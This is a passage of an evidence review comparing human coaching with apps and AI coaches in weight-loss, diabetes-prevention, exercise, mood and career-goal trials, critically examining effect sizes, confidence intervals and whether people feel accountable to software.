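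Being in a trial may also provide what Simon and colleagues call "an implicit form of human accountability", so these trials probably understate what a coach would add for someone who downloads an app at home. POWeR fits this explanation, because its uncoached participants had the least human contact and its coaching had the clearest effect on use.

### Weight loss with and without a coach

Human support has a clearer effect on weight. *An adaptive behavioral intervention for weight loss management* (Spring, Pfammatter and colleagues, 2024) reports the SMART trial, which gave 400 adults an activity tracker, a Wi-Fi scale and an app with daily feedback. Half started with the technology alone, while the other half also had 12 weekly calls of 10 to 15 minutes with a coach, who could see their data on a dashboard. After six months, those who started with technology alone had lost an average of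 2.8 kg, compared with 4.8 kg for those who started with a coach as well.

The researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, hoping to show that the cheaper treatment was not much worse. They had decided in advance that a gap of 2.5 kg would be too large. The estimated gap was 2.0 kg, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.9 kg. That range excludes zero but includes gaps above 2.5 kg, so the trial found a difference and could not show that it was acceptably small.

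This happened even though people who were losing too little weight soon got more help. According to Northwestern Medicine's *Tech Can’t Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment*, the researchers checked everyone's weight after two, four and eight weeks. Anyone losing less than half a pound a week was randomly assigned to one of two stronger treatments. The modest one added supportive messages. The vigorous one added messages plus either coaching, for people who had started without it, or meal replacements, for people who already had a coach. The researchers had expected this early help to make up for starting without a coach, but the gap was still there at six months. The vigorous treatment also worked no better than the modest one.

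The Northwestern headline overstates the trial's findings. A quarter of the people who began with technology alone lost at least 5 per cent of their weight without extra help, and even they had to return the devices after three months. The trial also ran from 2017 to 2021, so its app is a poor guide to what a coach built on a current language model could do. When the results came out, Bonnie Spring, who led the research, said an AI chatbot that could stand in for a human coach was "within reach".

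Adding coaches later worked better in another trial. In *An Adaptive Telephone Coaching Intervention for Patients in an Online Weight Loss Program*, Unick, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024) gave everyone the same year-long online programme. They randomly assigned participants at the start to 12 weekly calls, three weekly calls or none, but only people who had lost less than 4 per cent of their weight after a month received the calls. The 437 participants in the analysis include those who had lost more and so got no calls in any group. At four months, average weight loss was 7.0 per cent in the 12-call group, 6.2 per cent in the three-call group and 4.5 per cent in the no-call group. At a year, the 12-call group had still lost more than the no-call group (5.5 per cent compared with 3.9 per cent), but the three-call group's average was no longer significantly better than the no-call group's.

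Coaching also reduced dropout. After a year, 94.2 per cent of the three-call group and 89.7 per cent of the 12-call group were still in the study, compared with 79.3 per cent of the group without calls. Both coached groups watched more of the video lessons and recorded their weight and calories on more days.

Differences between the trials may explain why this coaching succeeded when the "vigorous" treatment in SMART seemed to add nothing. Unick and colleagues compared coaching with no extra help, whereas everyone in SMART who needed more help got at least the messages, and for half the participants the vigorous option was meal replacement. Unick and colleagues' coaches also completed at least 94 per cent of planned calls, while in POWeR fewer than half of the people offered coaching took any. Participants in Unick and colleagues' trial had attended an orientation session and staff had weighed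 them in person, so they may have been more committed, or less inclined to ignore a call from people they had met.

### When users choose their own coach

The largest study of human coaching, Kapoor, Narayanan and Manchanda's *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*, examined about 65,000 users of HealthifyMe, an Indian weight-loss app. Some paid for a plan with an AI coach called Ria, while others paid for Ria plus human coaches; users were not assigned to the plans at random. Michigan Ross' *Human-AI Coaching Models Boost Weight Loss* reports that users with both lost an average of 2.12 kg over three months, 74 per cent more than the 1.22 kg lost by users with Ria alone. Because everyone in the study had the AI coach, it measures what people add to software but not how the software would compare with a human coach working alone.

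People who pay for a human coach may be more determined to lose weight than other users. To address this, the researchers used people's earlier behaviour on the app's free plan, which let them track food and weight but offered no coaching. They trained a statistical model to predict who would choose a human coach, based on this behaviour and details such as age and body mass index. They then paired users who had chosen one with similar users who had not, and compared their weight loss.

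Suppose Ruth and Amir are the same age and weight. Both spent four months on the free plan, logging their lunch twice a week, and then Ruth paid for a human coach and Amir for Ria alone. If Ruth loses more weight than Amir, her earlier habits can't be the reason, because Amir's were the same. But her reason for choosing a human coach could also explain the difference. If she had just learned that she was at risk of diabetes, she might have lost more weight with any coach or none.

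The matching worked well for measured behaviour. The two groups differed a lot beforehand in how often they logged food, but afterwards they were almost identical in this and in how much weight they had lost on the free plan. They still differed in age, body mass index and time on the free plan, although even small differences are statistically significant in a sample this large. The model also predicted people's choice of plan with more than 92 per cent accuracy, which suggests that many users had no close counterpart on the other plan.

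Some motives don't appear in the data, so Kapoor and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden difference between matched users would have to be to undermine their result. If hidden factors made one user's odds of choosing a human coach about 1.3 times the other's, and also strongly affected weight loss, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They find this reassuring because it is similar to figures in other published work, but it doesn't seem like much protection, since a doctor's warning could easily change someone's odds by more than that. The study is best read as support for the randomised trials, which found effects in the same direction, and its 74 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

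### How much of this is accountability?

In all of these studies, the coach did more than hold people accountable. Selfapy's therapists discussed the week's topic and helped people plan activities. In Unick and colleagues' study, coaches drew up a meal plan with each participant on the first call, then solved problems and set small goals on later calls. HealthifyMe's coaches designed diets and answered questions. If a participant lost weight, it may have been because they felt answerable to the coach or because they had a better meal plan.

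The POWeR calls came closest to providing accountability alone. They were mostly about whether people had used the site, and coaches answered questions by pointing to the relevant part of it. These calls increased use but had little visible effect on weight, while Unick and colleagues' calls, which included meal plans and problem solving, improved both use and weight loss. This might mean that accountability gets people to open the programme and advice helps them lose weight. But Unick and colleagues' coaches also spent at least 75 minutes with people who took all their calls, compared with about 15 in POWeR, so the amount of coaching may explain the difference.

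POWeR is also the only one of these trials that measured how accountable people felt. Participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether the coach noticed when they used the website. The average was 4.11 among people who took both calls, 3.72 among those offered coaching who took one call or none, and 3.63 among those with the website alone. Felt accountability did not differ significantly between the people offered coaching and the rest. This is weak evidence against accountability as the explanation, because only 92 of the 511 participants responded and the heaviest users were the most likely to answer. With so few responses, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

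People without a coach scored near the middle of the scale, although nobody had called them or promised to. Dennison and colleagues suggest that weekly weigh-ins, tailored feedback and the site's human tone may have created some accountability. However, the questionnaire asked this group about "the POWeR team" instead of a coach, so they may have been thinking of the researchers behind the website.

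Results from the on-demand group in the insomnia trial also hint that help isn't all that matters. These patients could get help from a psychologist but never had to expect one to check on them, and they finished less of the course than the basic group. But the two groups had only 85 patients in total, and interviews suggested that some patients who needed support never asked for it. The on-demand group may therefore have received little more help than the basic group, as well as no more accountability.

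People should feel most accountable while they expect another call. But from the fifth month to the twelfth, after all the coaching had ended, both coached groups in Unick and colleagues' trial still recorded their weight and calories more often than the group without calls. Accountability to the coach can't easily explain this unless it had first helped people form a habit, and better skills or early success would explain it just as well. The 12-call group also did not lose significantly more weight than the three-call group, which counts somewhat against accountability, although the 12-call group watched more lessons while their calls continued.

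HealthifyMe users with human coaches logged food 102 times a week, compared with about 50 times for users with only the AI coach, Ria. They may have logged more because they knew somebody would read the log, but a coach who needs the log to give advice will also ask for it. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Can Coach You to Lose Weight*, Sridhar Narayanan, one of the researchers, offers accountability and empathy as possible reasons for the coaches' success. He points out that rescheduling a call with a person takes more effort than swiping away a notification.

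The relationship with a therapist might be what helps. In the Selfapy trial, participants rated how well they and their therapist agreed on goals and tasks and how much they trusted each other. Halfway through, ratings were about the same with and without calls, but they were somewhat higher with calls by the end. Participants who gave higher ratings improved more, although people who are getting better may also view their treatment more favorably. The group without calls had no therapist but still had to rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", so their answers presumably reflect what they thought of the course.

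Being answerable to a person can also put people off. In POWeR, 54 of the 247 people offered coaching withdrew from the study, compared with 10 of the 264 who weren't offered it. Most withdrew soon after learning that they would have a coach or around the time of the first call. Someone without a coach can quit by never logging in again, whereas someone who expects a call has to cancel it, so coaching probably drove fewer people away from the website than these figures suggest. Still, it seems that many people didn't want the call. In the HealthifyMe study, heavier users benefited less from human coaches than lighter users did, which the researchers think may be because they found it embarrassing to discuss their weight with a person.

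To test the effect of accountability alone, researchers could give two groups the same advice in equally friendly calls, but let only one group's coaches see participants' data and ask about missed days. If that group did better, the advantage would come from the checking and asking, which software can also do. If both groups did equally well, an AI coach would need to match the human's advice and company, and its weekly question about missed walks would matter much less.

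## Trials that put software in the coach's place

Trials that add a coach to a programme show what the coach contributes. Testing whether software can replace the coach requires comparing people who have a human coach with people who have only software, and researchers have rarely done this. In *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies of AI programmes for people at risk of diabetes, only one of which was a randomised trial. That trial is probably the best evidence so far on whether software can replace a health coach.

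### The diabetes prevention trial

The Diabetes Prevention Program is a year-long American course for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Coaches help them eat better, exercise more and lose weight. *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention* (Shaywitz, 2025) reports that intensive coaching in the original trial cut new cases of diabetes by 58 per cent over three years compared with a placebo. But few people take the course. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) puts participation at about 35 per cent even among people referred to it, and attributes this to travel, timetables, cost and lack of motivation.

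Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, compared automated with human coaching in 368 adults with prediabetes and a high body mass index. They randomly referred 183 people to Sweetch, an app with a connected scale and no human coaching. They referred the other 185 to remote groups led by human coaches, with 16 weekly sessions and less frequent ones for the rest of the year.

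People met the trial's main goal if, after a year, they had lost at least 5 per cent of their weight, lost at least 4 per cent and averaged 150 minutes of physical activity a week, or lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Anyone whose HbA1c reached the diabetic range during the trial did not meet the goal, regardless of their other results.

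| Outcome | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| **Reached the main goal** | **31.7%** | **31.9%** |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and averaged 150 active minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The HbA1c row covers only the 130 people in each group who started with an HbA1c in the prediabetic range. The abstract of Ekwunife and colleagues' review gives 12.6 and 12.4 per cent as the trial's combined result, but those figures cover only one of the three ways to succeed.

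In the main result, the app and the human coaches had almost the same success rate. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app noninferior, or acceptably close to human coaching, if they could be confident that its success rate was no more than 15 percentage points lower. The estimated difference was 0.2 points in the coaches' favour, and the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval extended to 8.2 points, well within the 15-point margin. In the worst case within that interval, about 24 per cent of people would succeed with the app and 32 per cent with coaches.

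A margin of 15 percentage points is generous, though. Abusamaan and colleagues, who wrote the trial's protocol, thought a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent was more likely, but they assumed 50 per cent when calculating the sample size because that gave the largest and therefore safest sample. Only 32 per cent of participants succeeded with coaches, so an app could have had little more than half that success rate and still been within the margin. The confidence interval is more useful than the finding of noninferiority because it rules out a gap that large.

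### Who started and who finished

More people started and completed the programme with the app, but the protocol defined completion differently for each group. People with coaches had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and take part over at least nine months. People with the app had to use it in at least eight weeks of the first six months, with at least nine months between installing it and their last week of use. Opening an app at some point during a week is much easier than attending a class at a set time, so the gap of almost 14 points in completion doesn't show that the app was better at keeping people going.

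Participants with the app began their programme after 11 days and those with coaches after a median of 26, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, which describes a 2026 follow-up by the same research team. These delays were mostly due to the trial's design. The researchers deliberately sent out the app and scale eight to 12 days after people enrolled, while people with coaches had to wait for the next group to begin. Staff at both Sweetch and the coaches' organisations could make up to five attempts to sign someone up, so even the automated programme began with some human follow-up.

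Shaywitz points out that if the coaches reached fewer people but had as many successes, they must have done slightly better with the people they reached. If everyone who met the goal had started their programme, the success rates among starters would be 34 per cent with the app and 39 per cent with coaches. But some people probably lost weight without starting. If a fifth of the non-starters in each group met the goal on their own, the gap among starters would shrink from about five points to two. People who join a class with a fixed timetable may also be more determined than people who install an app, so even the remaining gap might not be due to coaching.

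### How Sweetch decides what to send

Sweetch replaces a coach mainly with notifications that adapt to the user. Suppose Ruth has prediabetes and installs the app. It automatically tracks her steps, sleep, location and calendar, and she enters other information, such as what she eats. The app uses these data to guess what is getting in her way, such as a lack of ability, opportunity or motivation. If her calendar is full on Tuesday, it treats lack of opportunity as the problem and might suggest a short walk between two meetings. It then adjusts later messages based on how she responds. This is reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward.

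Sources differ on what the system is rewarded for. Abusamaan and colleagues write that it assesses whether a message leads to action. In a set of slides titled *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, the trial's lead investigator, Mathioudakis (2026), says it learns which prompts, content and timing "elicited engagement". These are different targets, since a message may get Ruth to open the app without getting her to act on it. She can switch the notifications off, but she can't choose when or how often they arrive.

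The version in the trial could detect that Ruth had skipped a walk and send her another prompt, but it never asked her to explain why. It did not use a language model and was not designed to hold a conversation or imitate a coach. It did have a leaderboard and competitions, through which other users might have noticed her activity.

A survey suggests that Sweetch may have helped people mainly as a convenient way to keep a record, rather than through its notifications. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 128 app users at the end of the year. Half agreed that the scale had helped them achieve their goals, 47 per cent said the same of weight tracking, and 45 per cent of activity tracking. Only 29 per cent agreed about the notifications, and the most common response to the leaderboard and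 the competitions was neutral. However, people aren't always good judges of what changed their behaviour, and a well-timed prompt might work without being memorable.

A study in rural India also gives some reason to doubt that adaptive messages add much. Ekwunife and colleagues report that about 1,000 adults without diabetes received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months, either personalised by AI or fixed. The two groups had the same change in body mass index and the same odds of being active for at least 30 minutes a day. However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and two messages a week give an algorithm much less data than Sweetch receives continuously.

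### What people thought of the app, and how much they used it

In the follow-up that EMJ describes, participants rated their programme on a 30-item scale. Human coaching scored higher than the app in every area, and its lowest score was above the app's highest. At the end of the year, 46.5 per cent of people with the app said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5 per cent of people with a coach said they would have preferred the app.

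Each person had tried only one of the two, so these answers partly compare a real programme with an imagined one. Almost a third of the people with coaches would rather have had the app. But the trial admitted only people willing to accept either programme, so those who would never use an automated coach, or never join a group, were probably missing from both sets of answers.

*Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching*, which covers 35 studies, found that people typically engaged more with human coaches and were more satisfied with them. The diabetes trial fits that pattern for satisfaction but not for engagement. Most of the studies in the review were small, early tests of whether people would accept a programme, so they are weak evidence of what happens over a year. Convenience may also matter more over a year than in a short study, since people can miss sessions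 even when they like their coach.

Lalani and colleagues also examined whether people who used Sweetch more did better. They analysed 151 of the 183 people referred to it, excluding those who lacked final results or had started medication that could affect the outcome. The median person opened the app on 98 days out of about 330, and use gradually declined over the year. The third who used it most, on more than 175 days, had 2.6 times the odds of reaching the main goal compared with the third who used it least, on 49 days or fewer. The association could be very strong or very weak, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 6.0. People in the middle third did not do significantly better than the lightest users.

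These results do not establish that opening the app more often made people healthier. Lalani and colleagues note that frequent users may have been more motivated to begin with, and that success may have led people to use the app more. For example, a user who loses two kilos in the first month may enjoy opening the app to look at the graph. The heaviest users were also older, with a median age of 65 compared with 52 among the lightest users, and the analysis did not adjust for age. Heavier use was not associated with more physical activity, which weakens the case that use caused the improvement, because getting people to move is a large part of the app's purpose.

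The researchers could also undercount use. If Ruth read a notification on her locked phone, went for a walk and never opened the app, they would count the day as one without use.

### Does the tie make accountability dispensable?

People using Sweetch had no human coach to answer to. They liked the app less than people in the remote class liked their coaches, but they were just as likely to reach the goal. The trial is good evidence that a doctor can refer patients to the app without expecting much worse results than from a remote class. It is only weak evidence that accountability to a person makes no difference.

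The Sweetch trial had no group without a programme, so the results would also have been a tie if neither the app nor the coaches had much effect. Some people reach the goal unaided, and the HbA1c target may be quite easy to hit. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial of Alive-PD, a fully automated programme that set people weekly goals and gave them feedback. Over six months, average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with Alive-PD and by 0.18 points with usual care. The average reduction without a programme was therefore close to the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch trial. Thirty-five people in each of that trial's groups achieved this reduction, so it probably accounts for more than half of the successes.

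The activity figures are no more reassuring, because even allowing for their flaws, they don't suggest that the app made its users much more active. During the trial, people with the app were active for a median of 210 minutes a week and people with coaches for 174. But the 151 app users whom Lalani and colleagues analysed had a median of 250 minutes before they started. The figures cover slightly different people, and the protocol counted time without the activity monitor as inactivity, which would make later months look worse if people got tired of wearing it.

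Alive-PD's advantage over usual care is better evidence that an automated programme can help, though not that it can match a coach.

People also checked on the participants who used the app. Research staff weighed them and tested their blood at the start, after six months and after a year, and phoned before each visit. Participants wore an activity monitor for a week every month, and could earn up to $240 for attending the visits and wearing the monitor. The researchers tried to limit their influence. They did not promote engagement with either programme, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), and the protocol required staff to send questions back to the programme's own providers. But participants knew from the start that someone would weigh them six months later. Two follow-up visits are much less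 contact than a coach's weekly question, but they may have given the app's users some of the accountability that the app lacked.

Accountability may also have helped in the human-led groups, but the fixed session times may have cancelled out the benefit. A person who never attends cannot feel answerable to the coach for long. If coaching made people who attended more likely to succeed but the schedule put others off, the overall result could still be a tie. This would also explain why the SMART weight-loss trial had such a different result. Its participants could get coaching calls without giving up the convenience of the app, and those who had both lost more weight than those who started with the app alone.

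The researchers made the human-led programme unusually easy to join. They paid all its costs and paused enrolment whenever no new group was due to start within 30 days. The pandemic had moved the sessions online, so nobody had to travel. Almost 83 per cent of people started it, compared with about 35 per cent of those referred in ordinary practice. The app's advantage in reaching people could therefore be larger outside a trial, which is a good reason to offer it whether or not accountability matters.

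The coaching in the trial may also have been weaker than human coaching can be. Participants had a weekly group with a set curriculum, whereas Ruth's coach has read her log and wants to know about her two missed walks. Shaywitz, who trained alongside some of the original programme's coaches, remembers them as "determined and relentless". They pestered, humoured and listened to their patients. He writes that later versions of the programme have usually achieved about half the original effect. Sweetch has matched an ordinary remote class, but nobody has compared it with coaches like those in the original programme.

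Because Sweetch did not act like a coach, its results provide little evidence about whether an AI coach can make people feel accountable. A conversational version might do better by asking people about their week, or worse if they found the questions tiresome. Mathioudakis lists "Sweetch 2.0", a version with a language model, among the team's future directions.

### Adding a conversational coach to an app

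Bloom is an exercise app with a conversational coach called Beebo, a cartoon bee that runs on a language model. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people the app for four weeks and randomly assigned some of them to a version without Beebo or any other use of the language model.

Both versions let people set goals, plan their week, receive reminders and watch a garden grow on their phone as they made progress. Beebo also interviewed users at the start about their goals, past attempts and obstacles, then helped them draw up a weekly plan and checked in on their progress. If it rained or the user felt unwell, Beebo could change the plan. Its designers wanted it to draw out people's own reasons for exercising instead of giving orders. According to Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*, simply telling a language model to conduct the interview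 didn't work, because it wandered off topic and gave advice nobody had asked for. The team therefore made it choose one of 11 conversational strategies, such as asking an open question, before it wrote each reply.

People became more active with both versions, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as those without it and completed slightly more of their planned activities, but they were not clearly more active overall. Beebo seems to have changed how they thought about exercise. They believed more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed it more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

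Jörke and colleagues argue that these changes in attitude may help people stay active in the long run. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to test it, and the changes could also make some people less active. Some users learned from Beebo that gardening and moving around the kitchen count as activity. This may encourage people who thought exercise required a gym, but it may also persuade others that they already do enough.

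The study is similarly inconclusive about accountability. With about 27 people in each group, it could easily have missed a useful increase in activity, and it was not designed to settle that question. The version without Beebo was also a good app, which left less room for improvement than most commercial products would. But Beebo did ask people how their week had gone, and if answering to an AI coach had a large effect on behaviour, the study might have shown some sign of it. Perhaps Beebo was too forgiving for its questions to have much effect.

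An earlier pilot trial found no benefit from a simpler virtual coach. *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* (Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 106 adults to one of three versions of a four-week course that encouraged them to do more pleasant activities. One group took the course alone. A second group also had a cartoon coach that gave written feedback at the start and end of each lesson, and a third got phone messages chosen by a reinforcement-learning system. The messages informed, encouraged or sympathised, depending on which kind had previously led the person to record their mood.

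Among the 92 people who started the course, those with no extra support read an average of 25.0 pages, those with the virtual coach 23.1, and those with the messages 20.6. People without extra support also recorded slightly more mood ratings on average. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with the virtual coach raising the average number of pages read by four or five or lowering it by eight.

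The participants also had little room to improve. Most had mild symptoms or none, and they were keen enough to sign a paper consent form and post it back. The message system had only four weeks, and probably spent the first one or two learning.

The virtual coach had a more basic problem holding people accountable, because it appeared only when they logged in. It could congratulate Ruth for finishing a lesson, but it couldn't ask why she hadn't logged in for ten days. A coach most needs to reach the people who stay away, and the short phone calls in the POWeR weight-loss trial were meant to do that.

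Automated support did better in a trial, cited by Amarti and colleagues, of employees with mild symptoms of depression. A chatbot raised completion of an online therapy course from 19.2 to 34.8 per cent. That is a larger gain than POWeR's human coaches achieved, although the courses and participants were too different for a fair comparison. Completion was low without the chatbot, which left a lot of room for improvement. Neither trial shows how well automated coaches work in general.

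### Coaches for goals at work

Trials outside health have also produced conflicting results. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compared two ten-month randomised trials, one of human coaches and one of a chatbot. In both, people with a coach made significantly more progress towards their goals than people without one, and progress was similar with either kind of coach.

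The two trials are decent evidence that the chatbot was better than nothing, but weaker evidence that it was as good as a person. Nobody was randomly assigned to one kind of coach or the other, and the trials recruited different people, so differences between the participants could have hidden a difference between the coaches.

Terblanche later worked on a trial that compared human and chatbot coaching directly. A guide from Deeper Signals, a vendor, describes it as a 2026 trial by de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack in which 114 senior leaders got a human coach, a chatbot coach or no coaching. The researchers measured progress on goals, motivation, resilience and wellbeing. People Managing People, a trade publication, reports that human coaching substantially improved every outcome, while the chatbot did no better than no coaching on any of the main measures.

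People Managing People attributes the contrast to the task. In 2022 the chatbot led people through a structured method for reaching a goal, which suits software because it can ask the same questions reliably. In 2026 it had to help senior leaders with open-ended questions about their development, where a good coach adjusts to the other person from moment to moment. That may be right, but the 2026 trial also measured progress on goals, and the chatbot apparently failed on that measure too. Senior leaders may have needed less help with structure, or they may have taken a chatbot less seriously, ignoring a demanding question that they might accept from an experienced coach.

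The chatbot may have helped even though it didn't beat the control group. If the 114 people were split evenly, each group had 38, and a trial of that size can easily miss a moderate benefit. The trial does count against this chatbot being an equal substitute for human coaching, which had effects large enough to detect.

People Managing People warns that unsupervised chatbots serve people with little confidence worst, because people who began with more confidence and hope got more out of coaching. This doesn't follow, since confident people may do better with any coach. To show that less confident people particularly need a human, the researchers would have to find that the gap between human and chatbot coaching was wider for them.

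The chatbot in the 2026 trial also lacked the memory and access to context that newer products have. This could matter for accountability, since a coach with no record of what a client promised last week can't ask about it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have registered a newer comparison, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching* (2026), a randomised trial of certified human coaches against AI-powered coaching. It is due to finish in July 2027.

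## Whether people feel answerable to a machine

An AI coach could get the same results as a human one without anybody feeling answerable to it, as Sweetch perhaps did. Whether software can also supply accountability is a separate question, and sceptics have a simple argument that it can't:

1. People are accountable only to an evaluator whose judgement matters to them.
2. A machine's judgement does not matter to people in that way.
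3. Therefore a machine can remind people of their goals but cannot hold them to account.

If this is right, Ruth will treat her app's Sunday question about missed walks much like a low-battery warning. She may act on it or swipe it away, but she won't feel she owes the app an explanation.

Some evidence suggests that the evaluator has to matter to the person being evaluated. In Klein's slider experiment, showing a goal to someone helped only when that person seemed to be an expert. But an evaluator can matter for reasons other than their opinion. A taxpayer may not care whether a tax inspector likes her, but she will prepare her answers carefully because the inspector can fine her. Software can impose penalties too, for example by keeping a deposit. Sceptics therefore need a narrower claim, that people don't mind disappointing a machine. If that is true, it is still a problem for most AI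 coaches, which have little to offer or withhold except approval.

### Are computers social actors?

The usual reply to sceptics is that people apply social rules to machines whether they mean to or not. This idea, known as "computers are social actors", comes from experiments that Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran in the 1990s. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that participants returned a computer's politeness and favoured computers on their own team, even while they denied that computers deserved social treatment.

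In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave higher ratings, as though they didn't want to offend the computer. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people worked longer and better for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different one. This matters for coaching because the supportive accountability model treats reciprocity as part of what entitles a coach to ask questions.

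Even if these findings are sound, they don't fully resolve the sceptic's doubt, because Ruth may say "please" to her phone out of habit without caring how it rates her week.

The politeness finding may also be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten in each group. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same machine or a different one, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original. Reeves and Nass had argued that social responses to machines are automatic and would not fade with experience. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop once they are used to it, in which case chatbots will lose their effect too.

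That prediction goes well beyond the data. The computer in the experiment had no name, face or voice and never called itself "I", so it was very unlike a modern chatbot. Heyselaar also points out that people today may assume all computers share their data, and so may have been equally polite in both rooms. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which reviews research on conversations with AI, reports that people still judge polite systems more trustworthy, although there is nothing social behind the courtesy.

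An older experiment comes closer to the sceptic's point, because it involved being judged. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview over an audio link. Every student heard the same distorted recording, but the experimenters told half that the interviewer was a person and half that it was an AI program. Students told it was a person smiled during 13 per cent of the questions and filled silences during 47 per cent, compared with 8 and 28 per cent for those told it was a program.

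At the end, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the job. Students who got it were more excited than those who didn't, whether they thought the interviewer was a person or a computer. They seem to have cared about the computer's decision, even though they made less effort to impress it. They also rated the two interviewers much the same and reported similar emotions, although the experiment was too small to rule out differences. A questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in behaviour, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure accountability only by asking people.

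### The Leon trial

The most direct test so far is the trial of Leon, the AI career coach that Schimpf and colleagues built. They recruited 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States and asked each to set three career goals for the coming month. A control group only typed in their goals. A second group first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering five written questions about their career, priorities and constraints. The rest covered similar topics in a conversation with Leon, which lasted 22 minutes on average. Leon asked follow-up questions and invited people to check in later.

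Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress. The analysis covers the 323 who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. The table shows the Leon group's lead over each other group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Leon compared with the questionnaire | Leon compared with no support |
|---|---|---|
| Felt accountability, just after setting goals | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Felt accountability, two weeks later | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.29 |
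| Progress towards goals, two weeks later | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.33 |

The top row is the best evidence against the sceptic. A conversation with software made people feel more accountable than a questionnaire on similar topics did. One of the four statements they rated was about whether "the goal-setting system" would hold them accountable for reaching their goal. Some may have taken "the system" to mean the researchers, who were expecting them back in two weeks. But the researchers were expecting the questionnaire group back too, so the difference between the groups probably comes from the conversation.

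The feeling wasn't strong, however. Leon's users averaged just under 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a typical user neither agreed nor disagreed that anything would hold them accountable. Although they felt more accountable than people who filled in the questionnaire, they made about as much progress.

Schimpf and colleagues still conclude, from a mediation analysis, that Leon's main advantage over the questionnaire was accountability. This kind of analysis splits a treatment's effect into the part that works through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Leon raised felt accountability by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire. Among people in the same group, each extra point of felt accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect through accountability of 0.15 points. The remaining direct effect was −0.03, and the total was 0.11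 points on a seven-point scale.

The indirect effect can be statistically significant even though the total effect is not. The estimate of the total effect is noisy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.48, so a real benefit of 0.15 and no benefit would both fit the data well.

Only half of the calculation comes from the experiment. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can say that Leon caused the 0.51-point rise in felt accountability. They did not randomly vary how accountable people felt within each group, so the 0.29 is only a correlation. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done. Enthusiasm for the app could also explain the correlation. People who were more willing to recommend it also reported more accountability (a correlation of 0.50) and more progress (0.30), while accountability and progress were only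 weakly correlated with each other (0.19). Some participants may simply have rated everything highly.

The mediation result therefore shows what accountability would have contributed if the correlation were causal. It can't show that the correlation is causal, and it isn't evidence that Leon worked better than a form, since the study found no difference in progress between the two.

The comparison with the control group makes it less likely that feeling accountable caused people to make more progress. Leon's lead in accountability was largest there, so accountability should have explained more of the difference in progress. Yet 0.39 of the 0.43-point difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accountability and for how far the goals reflected people's own values, and the indirect effect through accountability was not significant. The results fit better with the explanation that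 both Leon and the questionnaire made people think about their goals before setting them. An exploratory analysis also supported this explanation, though it too relied on correlations.

The trial may have missed a benefit. In the questionnaire group, 53 people gave up during the first session, probably because of the 20-minute minimum, compared with 31 in the other two groups combined. Those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was. The groups' goals also differed, with 40 per cent of those set with Leon having nothing to do with careers, compared with 11 per cent in the questionnaire group. Leon's users also set more specific goals, and it is harder to persuade yourself that you are on track to send 12 job applications than to "do better at work".

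Leon's lead in accountability had nearly vanished after two weeks. Heyselaar would presumably expect this as the novelty wears off, but a simpler explanation is that the trial had only two sessions, so participants went two weeks without a check-in. Of Leon's users who gave written feedback, 19% asked for reminders or check-ins. Weekly check-ins from an AI coach might sustain the feeling of accountability, or they might teach people that ignoring them has no consequences.

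### Walking with an AI partner

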